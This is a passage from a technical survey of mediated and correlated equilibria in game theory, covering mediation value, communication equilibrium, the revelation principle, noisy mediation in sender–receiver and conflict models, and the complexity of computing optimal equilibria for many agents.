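| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 28/3 | 10.5 | 12 | 9/8 | 8/7 |
| Three agents, two servers | 32 | 36 | 40 | 9/8 | 10/9 |

In the server game, the fast server is worth 24 to an agent that uses it alone, 12 each to two agents, and nothing if all three use it. The slow server is worth 8 to each user, regardless of how many there are. Without a mediator, the best equilibrium has two agents on the fast server. Welfare would be higher with only one agent on it, but then either of the others would gain by joining. The mediator picks at random among the six ways of using both servers. An agent told "slow" doesn't know whether one or two others are on the fast server. Switching would give it 12 with probability 2/3 and nothing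 otherwise, an average of 8, which is the same as staying. The mediator can therefore keep two agents on the slow server half the time.

These ratios make sense only when payoffs are non-negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes them, even though the agents' incentives stay the same. For example, adding 10 to each payoff in Chicken would cut the mediation value from 1.125 to about 1.04. The mediation value also uses the *best* Nash equilibrium as its baseline, which agents without a mediator may fail to reach. In the Stag Hunt the mediation value is 1, yet a mediator that recommends "stag" to both hunters could be very useful if they would otherwise both hunt hares.

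For two agents with two actions each, Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value never exceeds 4/3. It can come as close to that as one likes. In the following family of games, the best Nash welfare is $x+1$, and equal probabilities on every pair except the worthless one give $4x/3$:

| | Other plays $b_1$ | Other plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $x$, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ | $x-1$, $x-1$ | 1, $x$ |

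The ratio is 10/9 at $x=5$ and about 1.32 at $x=100$.

Beyond this smallest case, the gain has no upper limit. Ashlagi and colleagues show this for three agents with a game in which every Nash equilibrium gives everyone zero. The payoffs below are listed in the order of agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses $b_1$ or $b_2$, and agent 3 chooses $c_1$ or $c_2$.

| | $b_1, c_1$ | $b_2, c_1$ | $b_1, c_2$ | $b_2, c_2$ |
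|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

The mediator tosses one coin to recommend either $(b_2,c_1)$ or $(b_1,c_2)$ to agents 2 and 3, and a separate coin to recommend $a_1$ or $a_2$ to agent 1. The expected payoffs are 3, 1 and 1/4, for a welfare of 4.25. This works only if agent 1 cannot see the coin shared by agents 2 and 3, so that it expects 3 from either action. If it could see that coin, it would play $a_1$ against $(b_2,c_1)$, and agent 3 would then switch to $c_2$. It would play $a_2$ against $(b_1,c_2)$, and agent 2 would then switch to $b_2$.

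The mediation value here is infinite because the denominator is zero, but the actual gain is 4.25. The equilibrium is fragile, since agents 1 and 3 are always indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

With two agents, the mediation value is unbounded if at least one of them has three or more actions. Ashlagi and colleagues prove this with games in which one combination of actions gives one agent a huge prize. If the prize is 2,500 and the games' other parameters are 3 and 0.01, the best Nash equilibrium has a welfare of 4, while a correlated equilibrium reaches about 29. Nearly all of the gain comes from a 1% chance that one agent gets the prize, so it may have little value to someone who cares about risk or about how welfare is shared between the agents.

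The enforcement value is unbounded even for two agents with two actions each. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating still lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 but gives the other agent 100 instead of 2, mutual cooperation yields a total payoff of 200. The mediator cannot achieve a total above 2.

### When recommendations are likely to help

Ashlagi and colleagues have more specific results for games like the server example, in which each agent picks one facility and the payoff depends only on how many others pick it. If crowding never raises a facility's payoff, recommendations can't improve on the best Nash welfare for two agents, regardless of the number of facilities. For three or more agents, the mediation value is again unbounded. If there are only two facilities and each additional user lowers a facility's payoff by a constant amount, the mediation value is at most about 1.618 for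 any number of agents. The largest value they found in that class is 9/8, so the true limit could be well below 1.618.

In some standard economic models, a mediator cannot help the players. Forges and Ray list two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither can gain from correlation at the other's expense. They also list competition between firms that choose how much to produce, if demand is linear and each firm's cost per unit is constant. The Nash equilibrium is then the only correlated equilibrium, so private recommendations cannot help these firms hold back output at their customers' expense in a single round of play.

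Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, prove that in all but a negligible set of games, if three or more agents randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has higher welfare. The argument is simplest when each of $n$ agents has two actions. There are then at most $2n$ obedience conditions, so by a standard fact about linear programming, a correlated equilibrium that is not an average of two others puts weight on at most $2n+1$ combinations of actions. If all $n$ agents randomise independently, however, all $2^n$ combinations have positive probability. With three agents, that is 8 combinations against a limit of 7, so the Nash equilibrium must be an average of two other correlated equilibria, at least one of which has welfare at least as high as the Nash equilibrium's. With two agents, there are only 4 combinations against a limit of 5, so the argument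 fails, although correlation may still help, as it does in Chicken.

Rudov and colleagues say such equilibria arise in costly voting, contests and markets where firms randomise their prices. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, and the better equilibrium may be another Nash equilibrium, which needs no mediator. Some agents can also end up worse off even when total welfare rises. To guarantee an improvement for every agent, more agents must be randomising, though the required number grows only logarithmically with the size of the group. Welfare here also counts only the agents. When sellers randomise their prices to avoid being undercut, better coordination among them may amount to collusion against their customers, a risk that Rudov and colleagues point out.

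### Bargaining models and paid recommendations

Madmon and Tennenholtz applied recommendations to measured payoffs from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain with each other. They treated the choice of model as a game between two owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner picks one of 13 models, now rather old, and receives that model's average payoff against the other owner's model across many bargaining set-ups. In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their payoffs are about 0.047 and 0.026, for a total welfare of 0.073.

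The mediator in this study draws a pair of models and recommends one to each owner. It also offers vouchers, such as computing credits, that it pays only if both owners follow the recommendation. A linear program sets the probability of each pair and the voucher amounts together. The obedience conditions are the same as above, except that the expected vouchers are added to the payoff from obeying. Welfare rises by about 29.6% to 0.0952, and the expected cost of the vouchers is 0.0073, or about 10% of the original welfare.

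In the solution, two pairs of models account for about 91% of the recommendations, and over 90% of the voucher money goes to Alice for accepting the most common pair. Each time the mediator recommends that pair, her voucher is worth about 0.0104, more than a fifth of what she earned without the mediator.

The 29.6% gain includes the effect of the vouchers, which change the payoffs so that owners will follow some recommendations they would otherwise reject. Madmon and Tennenholtz give no figure for recommendations without vouchers, so the contribution of correlation alone is unknown. Their objective also subtracts the cost of the vouchers from welfare, and by that measure the gain is about 20%. Whether to subtract it depends on whose money is counted, since the owners receive what the mediator pays. The calculation also assumes that the owners know the payoffs and respond to them exactly,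 and no recommendations were given to real owners, human or otherwise.

### The agents can ignore the mediator

Under the obedience conditions, an agent should follow its recommendation *if the others follow theirs*, but the conditions give no reason to expect that the others will. Aumann's 1987 paper offers a partial answer. Suppose all the agents start from the same probabilities about the world, each maximises its expected payoff given what it has learned, and all of this is common knowledge. Then their actions, as an outside observer would predict them, form a correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator. This result depends on the shared starting probabilities. Without them, Aumann shows, each player in a zero-sum game can expect to win 3 from the other. The theorem also does not determine which correlated equilibrium the agents will play, and the possibilities include every Nash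 equilibrium.

*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) states the difficulty precisely. As with babbling in direct talk, an agent has no reason to follow its message if the others ignore theirs. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium when a mediator is added, whatever the mediator sends. In Chicken, for example, two agents can ignore their recommendations and keep playing the equilibrium in which one always pushes on and the other always yields, which leaves welfare at 9.

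Agents may also respond to the recommendations in a way that the designer did not intend. Whitmeyer uses a game from the economist Indrajit Ray, a relative of Chicken:

| | Other plays $x$ | Other plays $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 4/3, 4/3 | 7, 2 |
| $y$ | 2, 7 | 5, 5 |

The mediator recommends $x$ to both agents with probability 1/8 and each of the two mismatched pairs with probability 7/16. Obeying is a strict equilibrium, meaning that an agent that deviates alone does worse. If both agents always do the opposite of what they are told, that is also a strict equilibrium. An agent told $y$ knows that the other was told $x$ and will play $y$, so its best action is $x$. An agent told $x$ expects the other to play $x$ with probability 7/9, which makes $y$ slightly better. Both agents prefer this second equilibrium, which gives them about 4.56 each, compared with 4.10 for obeying. A designer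 who wanted them to obey for some other reason could not count on it.

### When plain recommendations are the best device

A designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the agents play has to decide how much to worry about the bad ones. Whitmeyer represents this attitude by a rule that assigns a value to the set of equilibrium payoffs the designer could get from a device, between the worst and the best of them. Whitmeyer then asks which attitudes make it safe, in every game, to consider only plain recommendations that the agents are willing to obey.

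If everyone knows the payoffs, and if raising the designer's payoff for every combination of actions never lowers the value, the answer is the family of rules

$$\text{value}=\max\{\text{worst},\; h(\text{best})\},$$

where $h$ is a continuous, increasing function that never exceeds its argument. It may also equal minus infinity. An optimist, who counts on the best equilibrium, has $h(b)=b$. A pessimist, who looks only at the worst, has $h=-\infty$. In between is, for example, a designer who takes a fixed amount $c$ off the best payoff and compares the result with the worst.

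For a designer in Chicken who cares about welfare, the worst Nash equilibrium gives 9 and the best correlated equilibrium gives 10.5. The optimist values the best recommendations at 10.5, and the designer with the discount values them at $10.5-c$ as long as $c$ is below 1.5. The pessimist can never do better than 9, because the agents can always play the worst Nash equilibrium, and a badly chosen device can add even worse equilibria. For example, agents are willing to obey a mediator that recommends each unequal pair with probability 0.4 and tells both to push on with probability 0.2, which gives welfare of 7.2. Pessimists lose nothing by restricting themselves to plain recommendations, but only because no device can raise their worst case above the worst Nash equilibrium. For other attitudes, such as averaging the best and worst payoffs, Whitmeyer constructs three-agent games in which another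 kind of message does strictly better, because it preserves the good equilibrium but removes the one in which agents do the opposite of what they hear.

The result is much less favourable to plain recommendations when payoffs depend on facts that the mediator knows and the agents don't. Only the optimist can then rely on them in every game. Whitmeyer's simplest example has two agents, each with two actions, one of which is its "target". A random draw makes one agent the leader and the other the follower. The leader gets 0 on its target and −1 off it, whatever the follower does. The follower's payoffs depend on both:

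| | Leader on target | Leader off target |
|---|---|---|
| Follower on target | 0 | −2 |
| Follower off target | −1 | 1 |

The designer wants both agents on target. The mediator knows the targets and the roles, and the agents know neither.

If the mediator only recommends the target actions, each agent thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower. Averaged over the two roles, an agent gets 0 if both play their target actions, 0 if neither does, and −1 if only one does. Both agents disobeying is therefore an equilibrium, as is both obeying. If the mediator also announces who leads, the leader plays its target action whatever the follower does, and the follower does best to play its own, so both obeying is the only equilibrium.

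Whitmeyer's theorem is about what works in every game, so it doesn't imply that plain recommendations fail in any particular one. It does mean that a designer who worries that the agents will settle on the wrong equilibrium should consider telling them more than what to do. But extra information can also do harm. In Chicken, revealing the other agent's recommendation eliminates the gain.

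## Collecting private information: communication equilibrium

The hunter who privately knew the value of its hare had no reason to lie about it, so a mediator or the other hunter could have learned it by asking. Mediation is harder when an agent wants the mediator to believe something false. Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium*, and Roger Myerson, in papers from 1982 and 1986, developed the theory of what a mediator can still achieve in those cases.

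### One condition for honesty and obedience

Under a mediator of this kind, the agents report their types, receive private recommendations and then act. Let $t_i$ be agent $i$'s type, $\pi(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ its beliefs about the other agents' types, and $\mu(a\mid t)$ the probability that the mediator recommends the combination $a$ after the reports $t$. An agent that wants to cheat chooses two things: a report $r_i$, and a plan $\delta$ that specifies what it will do after each recommendation. The rule $\mu$ is a communication equilibrium if, for every agent, type, report and plan,

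$$\sum_{t_{-i}}\pi(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(a,t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}\pi(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid r_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(\delta(a_i),a_{-i},t).$$

The left side is the agent's expected payoff if it reports truthfully and obeys. The right side is its expected payoff if it reports $r_i$ and then follows the plan $\delta$, while everyone else stays honest and obedient. If each agent has only one possible type, there is nothing to report and the inequality reduces to the obedience conditions of the previous section. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, therefore describes such rules as a generalisation of correlated equilibrium.

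Truthfulness and obedience must be tested together, because an agent may lie in order to learn something from the recommendation and then disobey based on what it has learned. Separate tests would be simpler, but a rule can fail even when no obedient agent would want to lie and no honest agent would want to disobey.

The model of conflict in Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, provides an example. Two agents dispute something worth 1, and if they fight, only 0.6 of the value survives. Each agent is strong with probability 0.2 and weak otherwise, and knows only its own strength. In a fight between equals, each expects 0.3. A strong agent takes the whole 0.6 from a weak one. Suppose a mediator asks each agent for its strength and then does the following:

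- If both say they are weak, it proposes half each.
- If only one says it is strong, it proposes 0.6 for that agent and 0.4 for the other.
- If both say they are strong, it withdraws and they fight.

Either agent can reject a proposal and start a fight. An honest strong agent expects $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.3=0.54$. It can't improve on this by rejecting the 0.6, since a fight with a weak opponent is worth the same. If it claims to be weak and accepts whatever the mediator proposes, it expects only $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.4=0.48$, which is less than it gets by being honest.

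But the proposal reveals the opponent's strength to a strong agent that has claimed to be weak. A proposal of half means the opponent is weak, so the agent rejects it and takes 0.6 by force. A proposal of 0.4 means the opponent is strong, so the agent accepts. The agent's expected payoff is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$, which is more than it would get by reporting its strength honestly.

The mediator can remove the gain from lying by making its proposals less informative. When both agents say they are weak, it proposes 0.6 for the first agent with probability 1/8, 0.6 for the second with probability 1/8, and half each otherwise. A liar offered 0.4 can no longer tell whether its opponent is weak. The opponent is weak with probability 1/3, so a fight is worth $\tfrac13\times0.6+\tfrac23\times0.3=0.4$, no more than the proposal. Lying now yields 0.54, the same as telling the truth. Weak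 agents still never fight each other and still get half on average when they meet, so the change does not lower their payoffs.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, when agents act only once, a mediator that just collects types and recommends actions can do as well as any more complex arrangement, such as several rounds of questions, coded messages, or a chain of intermediaries. For any equilibrium of the game created by a communication system, with or without a mediator, some such mediator can produce the same outcomes, with honesty and obedience as an equilibrium.

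Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, outline a proof that goes back to Forges:

1. Give each agent a personal mediator that it controls. The agent reports its type to this assistant, which sends the messages that the agent would have sent in the original equilibrium, reads the replies and tells the agent what its original strategy would do next. The agent has no reason to deceive an assistant that carries out its own best strategy.
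2. Combine all the personal mediators and the original communication system into one central mediator, and fix their programs. The agents now report types to the centre and receive recommended actions from it.
3. Check the ways to cheat. An agent can still report type $r_i$ and then disobey. But in the original system it could already have sent the messages that an agent of type $r_i$ would have sent and then acted as it liked. That did not pay before, so it doesn't pay now.

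As Forges and Ray note, one special case of the principle is that a mediator can replace hints with plain recommendations in a correlated equilibrium. The principle lets the designer look for the best $\mu$ that satisfies the inequality above instead of searching through all possible protocols. For any fixed $r_i$ and $\delta$, the inequality is linear in $\mu$, so linear programming applies here too. The principle also sets an upper limit on what direct talk can achieve, since a mediator could achieve anything that agents achieve by talking.

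Honesty and obedience are only one equilibrium under the new rule, and, as with plain recommendations, the agents may settle on another. The principle also assumes that the agents trust the mediator with everything they know. In the original system, an agent might have revealed only a little of its information to anyone, whereas the central mediator of step 2 receives all of it.

### Games with several stages

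When agents act more than once, whether the revelation principle holds depends on how strict the definition of equilibrium is. Forges showed that it holds for Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out, because agents' plans need not be sensible in situations that never arise. Economists therefore usually prefer a stricter concept for these games, called sequential equilibrium. It requires each agent's plan to be sensible at every point, even after events that should not have happened, given beliefs that very rare mistakes could explain. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle fails for sequential equilibrium.

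Their example has two players and a mediator that also makes a move. Player 1 picks A, B or C and then privately sees the result of a fair coin toss. The mediator picks A or B. Player 2 learns only whether the two picks differ, and may then punish Player 1. Player 1 gains 1 if the picks differ, loses 1 if Player 2 punishes, and loses 3 by picking C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless Player 1 picked C and the coin came up heads, in which case Player 2 loses nothing.

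The designer wants the two picks to match, half the time on A and half the time on B, with no punishment. So the mediator recommends A or B to Player 1 and makes the same pick itself. Player 1 would gain by picking the other letter unless Player 2 threatened to punish a mismatch. The threat is believable only if Player 2, on hearing "punish", is certain that Player 1 picked C and saw heads.

Plain reports and recommendations cannot create that certainty. The mediator can't recommend C, since no sensible player would obey, so Player 1 can play C only by mistake. After this mistake, Player 1 would report whichever coin result made punishment less likely, regardless of what it had seen. Player 2 could then never assign a probability above one half to the combination of C and heads.

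One extra message solves the problem. Very rarely, the mediator gives Player 1 a "free pass", a promise that it will almost certainly disregard Player 1's later reports, so Player 1 has no reason to lie about the coin. If Player 1 then picks C by mistake and truthfully reports heads, the mediator may, again very rarely, break its promise and tell Player 2 to punish. When Player 2 is told to punish, it can therefore conclude that Player 1 picked C and that the report of heads was true. In equilibrium the probability of a free pass is zero, and the message serves only to explain an instruction that Player 2 should never receive.

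Sugaya and Wolitzky replace the revelation principle with a result that is almost as convenient. They call an action codominated if an agent could not justify it by any belief that fits its own information and the assumption that the others will avoid codominated actions in future. An outcome is possible in a sequential equilibrium, under some communication system, exactly when it is possible in a Nash equilibrium where agents report honestly and obey recommendations, and where no agent ever takes a codominated action, even after an unexpected event. A designer can therefore find the achievable outcomes by deleting the codominated actions and then proceeding as if the revelation principle held. One extra message per agent per period is enough to implement an outcome.

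The original principle still holds in several common cases, including when there is only one agent, when the agents only report and the mediator alone acts, and when each agent acts once and cares only about its own action and an unknown fact. It also holds when agents act repeatedly but have no private information that bears on later payoffs. The difficulty therefore arises mainly where several agents both learn things and act over time, as they do in many AI settings. The repair also requires that the mediator can make rare mistakes, because the free pass is one of those mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main results no longer hold if everybody is sure that the mediator never departs from its rule.

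Makris and Renou (2018), in *Information design in multi-stage games*, study an "omniscient" mediator that already knows everything that has happened so far in the game. It doesn't need reports from the agents, but it must make recommendations throughout the game. Giving each agent a complete plan at the start would achieve less, even if the plan were based on full knowledge of the facts.

### Why noise can make honesty pay

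The unequal proposals to weak pairs showed that a mediator can sometimes prevent a lie by revealing less. But in the Crawford–Sobel model, where an informed sender wants the receiver's action to be higher by $b$ than the receiver does, a mediator that passes on the sender's report, or withholds part of it, does no better than direct talk, because the sender could be vague without help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that for any $b$ below 1/2 the best mediator adds noise.

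For $b=0.3$, where a single message conveys nothing, this rule is optimal:

- If the sender reports a state below 2/15, recommend the action 0.3.
- If the sender reports a higher state, recommend 17/30 (about 0.57) with probability 45/52 (about 0.87), and otherwise recommend 0.3.

The receiver should obey. It hears 17/30 only when the state is between 2/15 and 1, and 17/30 is the midpoint of that range. It hears 0.3 a quarter of the time. The state is below 2/15 in just over half of those cases, and the average state across all of them is 0.3. The sender should be honest. If the state is 2/15, the sender most wants the receiver to choose 13/30, which is halfway between the two recommendations. In a lower state it prefers 0.3, and in a higher one it wants the highest available chance that the mediator recommends 17/30.

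Without the noise, a low report would prove that the state was below 2/15, and the receiver would respond with 1/15. A sender whose state is 0.1 wants an action of 0.4, so it would exaggerate. The noise mixes some high states in with the low ones, which raises the receiver's response to a low report to 0.3, close enough to 0.4 that the sender no longer gains by exaggerating. The drawback is that about 13% of the high reports have no effect. The receiver's expected loss is 0.07, compared with 0.083 when the sender can send only one message without a mediator. The sender's expected loss falls by the same amount, from about 0.173 to 0.16.

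No mediator can do better, as a short calculation shows. Call the receiver's expected loss $L$. Obedience means that each recommendation equals the average state given that recommendation, so $L$ is 1/12 minus the variance of the recommended action. Truthfulness fixes how the sender's expected loss changes with the state: its slope is $2(\theta+b-\bar y(\theta))$, where $\bar y(\theta)$ is the average action after a report of $\theta$. If we average the sender's loss over all states and use the fact that it must equal $L+b^2$, most of the terms cancel. What remains is

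$$\ell_0 = 3L-b(1-b),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the expected loss of a sender whose state is 0. A squared distance can't be negative, so

$$L\;\ge\;\frac{b(1-b)}{3}.$$

A rule reaches this bound when a sender with state 0 gets its favourite action, $b$, for certain. The rule above does that, and Goltsman and colleagues give a similar one for every $b$ below 1/2. (They credit its form to Blume, Board and Kawamura, who had studied a channel that sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one.)

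The table compares the receiver's expected loss under three arrangements. In the third, an arbitrator makes the decision and can force the receiver to carry it out. The best such arbitrator lets the sender choose any action up to $1-b$.

| Sender's bias $b$ | One message | Best mediator | Best binding arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
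| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A mediator helps most at intermediate biases, but the improvement is modest even there. At $b=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, being able to bind the receiver would help far more than the mediator's noise does. From $b=1/2$ upwards, direct talk, mediation and binding the receiver are all no better than ignoring the sender.

Several rounds of direct talk match the best mediator when $b$ is at most 1/8. The conversation with a lottery described earlier, for $b=0.1$, is an example: its loss of 0.0300 is exactly $b(1-b)/3$. To see why 1/8 is the limit, suppose that a conversation did as well as the best mediator. A sender with state 0 would then have to get the action $b$ for certain. Goltsman and colleagues show that in direct talk the senders who get $b$ must be those with states from 0 up to some cutoff, and nobody else. The receiver chooses $b$ only if these states average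 $b$, so the cutoff is $2b$. A sender just below the cutoff would like an action of about $3b$ and gets $b$, which is too low by $2b$. By posing as a sender from above the cutoff, it could get actions between $2b$ and $(1+2b)/2$. It stays honest only if even the highest of these is at least as far from $3b$ as $b$ is:

$$\frac{1+2b}{2}-3b\;\ge\;2b,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b\le\frac18 .$$

A mediator avoids this constraint because it can also recommend $b$ after some high reports. At $b=0.3$, only senders with states below 2/15 are sure to get the action 0.3, whereas under direct talk every sender with a state up to 0.6 would have to get it.

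Between 1/8 and 1/2, any conversation with a fixed number of rounds does worse than the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues do not know how much worse, because nobody has found the best conversation for this range. They expect the result to extend to conversations with no fixed limit on rounds but have not proved it.

### Mediation in conflict

In the Crawford–Sobel model, only one side has private information. Hörner and colleagues model a conflict in which both sides do, and there a mediator can help more. They ask how a mediator who cannot enforce anything can make a fight as unlikely as possible.

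The answer depends on two quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent is strong, $v$ the value that survives a fight, and $p$ the share of it that a strong agent expects to win from a weak one. Define

$$\lambda=\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \gamma=\frac{pv-\tfrac12}{\tfrac12-\tfrac v2}.$$

The first is the odds that an agent is strong. The second, $\gamma$, compares what a strong agent gains by fighting a weak opponent instead of splitting equally with what it loses by fighting another strong one. $\gamma$ is small when fights destroy a great deal.

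If $\lambda\ge\gamma$, strong opponents are so common that even a strong agent will accept half, and the agents don't need to communicate. If $\lambda<\gamma$, a mediator makes peace more likely than direct talk does when $\gamma<1$ or $\lambda>\gamma/2$, and otherwise adds nothing. The mediator is therefore useful when fighting is very destructive, or when strong agents are neither rare nor very common. The next table gives the highest probability of peace in four cases, all with $p=1$, which means that a strong agent who fights a weak one takes everything that survives.

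| Value left after a fight | Chance of being strong | Mediator | Direct talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 96% | 92% |

In the second case, the best mediator proposes half each to two weak agents. When one agent is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.7 for the strong one with probability 5/8 and half each with probability 3/8. When both are strong, it proposes half each with probability 1/2, and otherwise withdraws and lets them fight.

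A strong agent that knew it faced a weak one would insist on 0.7. But an agent that hears "half" knows only that its opponent is weak with probability 3/7, so a fight is worth $\tfrac37\times0.7+\tfrac47\times0.35=0.5$ and it may as well accept. The fights between strong agents are there to discourage bluffing. A weak agent that claims to be strong does well against another weak agent, but risks a fight with a truly strong one, in which it would get nothing.

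In direct talk, each side hears the other's claim. An agent that admits to being weak therefore always gets 0.3 against a strong opponent, compared with an average of 0.375 through the mediator. Because an agent loses more by admitting weakness in direct talk, a bigger threat is needed to keep weak agents from bluffing, and two strong agents have to fight 80% of the time instead of 50%. The mediator's advantage comes entirely from confidentiality and would disappear if the mediator collected the claims in an open meeting. Hörner and colleagues connect this with shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets each side in private.

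They also find that an arbitrator who could impose a settlement would secure no more peace than the mediator. In the same case, the best arbitrator gives a strong agent 0.625 against a weak one. A strong agent that knew its opponent was weak would refuse 0.625, so a mediator cannot propose it openly. The mediator can instead propose 0.7 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, which also averages 0.625, and the agent accepts either proposal. This equivalence does not hold in general, since binding power helped the sender and receiver above considerably.

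The mediator makes weak agents better off than direct talk does, but strong agents worse off. When half the agents are strong, a weak agent expects 0.4375 with the mediator and 0.4 from direct talk, while a strong agent expects 0.525 with the mediator and 0.54 from direct talk. An agent that doesn't yet know its strength should prefer the mediator, but one that knows it is strong would rather talk directly and might not agree to mediation if direct talk were the alternative.

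Some of the model's assumptions matter a lot. Direct talk is limited to a single simultaneous exchange of claims, followed by a public lottery. Hörner and colleagues tried some richer protocols and found that the mediator kept its advantage, but they have not proved this for all richer protocols. The private information in their model is about who would win a war. They note that Fey and Ramsay, who studied private information about each side's own cost of war, found no advantage for shuttle diplomacy. The mediator also has no stake in the result, unlike some mediators considered later.

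Perhaps the most awkward assumption is that the mediator can commit to walking away. After two agents have both said they are strong, a mediator who cares about peace would want to propose an equal split, which both would accept. If the agents expect that, weak ones risk less by bluffing. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that cannot commit to walking away is no more effective than direct talk. Such a commitment may be easier to write into a program than to expect of a diplomat, provided nobody can change the program after the agents report.

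## Computing recommendations for many agents

The games so far have had two or three agents, few enough for a person to work out the best recommendations by hand. Larger games require a computer, and the calculation can grow so fast with the number of agents that even a computer cannot finish it.

### The linear program and its size

Let $W(a)$ be the welfare from a combination of actions $a$, with one action for each agent. The best correlated equilibrium is the distribution $\mu$ that solves

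$$\max_{\mu}\;\sum_a \mu(a)\,W(a)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_a \mu(a)=1\ \text{ and }\ \mu(a)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } a,$$

subject also to the obedience conditions. This is a linear program with one unknown for each combination of actions. If $n$ agents have $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ combinations.

With 20 agents and two actions each, the program has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, unknowns, one for each combination of actions. By the counting argument given earlier, some best equilibrium uses at most 41 of these combinations, but the program has to find them among all the others. Good software can still solve a program of this size, but each additional agent doubles the number of unknowns, and 40 agents have about 1.1 trillion.

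The table of payoffs grows just as fast, reaching about 21 million entries for 20 agents. A computer can solve the program in polynomial time, meaning time that is at most some fixed power of the input's length. But Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, call this easy "for the wrong reason", since the input is already exponentially long. Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) point out that the games that arise in practice usually have much shorter descriptions. The useful question is whether a computer can find the best equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the short description.

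### Games with short descriptions

In an anonymous game, an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who they are. If the agents are also interchangeable and have two actions, the mediator can draw how many of them will take the first action and then pick those agents at random. This doesn't reduce the best achievable welfare, because averaging an equilibrium over every relabelling of the agents gives another equilibrium with the same welfare. With 20 agents, the mediator then only has to choose the probabilities of the 21 possible numbers from 0 to 20. The best recommendations in the server game above are drawn this way.

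Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give a polynomial-size linear program for all anonymous games, including those where agents have different payoffs. They also settle the question for several other kinds of game.

| Kind of game | What an agent's payoff depends on | Finding the best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Its own action and how many others take each action | Polynomial time |
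| Graphical, on a network that is close to a tree | Its own action and its neighbours' actions | Polynomial time |
| Graphical, on other networks | The same | NP-hard |
| Polymatrix | The sum of separate two-agent games against each of the others | NP-hard |
| Congestion | How many agents use each of the resources it has chosen | NP-hard |
| Scheduling | The total length of the jobs on the machine it has chosen | NP-hard |

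A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems for which no one has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The results concern the hardest cases of each kind. The server game is also a congestion game, but it is easy because its agents are interchangeable and have only two options.

The proof for graphical games turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every clause, where each clause can be satisfied by any one of three variables. Some agents each represent a variable, pick "true" or "false", and always get 0. The others each represent a clause, name one of its three variables, and get 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause. Welfare can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could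 find the best equilibrium could solve the puzzle.

Incentives cause no difficulty in this example, since an outcome that gives every agent its maximum payoff is automatically an equilibrium. An orchestrator that gave orders would have to solve the same problem. Jiang and Leyton-Brown likewise note in *Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria* that finding the best outcome is nontrivial even without incentive conditions.

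Finding *some* correlated equilibrium is much easier. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm does so in polynomial time for every kind of game in the table. It could miss an exact equilibrium, but Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013) fixed this in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. The equilibrium it finds may still have low welfare. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, prove that for games with short descriptions it is NP-hard in general to find a correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one. An exception they identify is aggregative games, where each agent cares only about its own action and some overall total. For these, they can efficiently compute an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest welfare.

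### Games played over time

When agents act several times and learn things along the way, a mediator that collects reports is, at least in theory, easier to design than one that only recommends, even though it has to guard against lies as well as disobedience. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows that a linear program can find the best communication equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play. For the main versions of correlated equilibrium in such games, finding the best one is NP-hard.

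The difference comes from what the mediator can remember. Suppose two agents each have one of ten types and then choose between two actions. A mediator that hears both types and remembers them needs 400 probabilities, one for each of the four combinations of actions for each of the 100 pairs of types.

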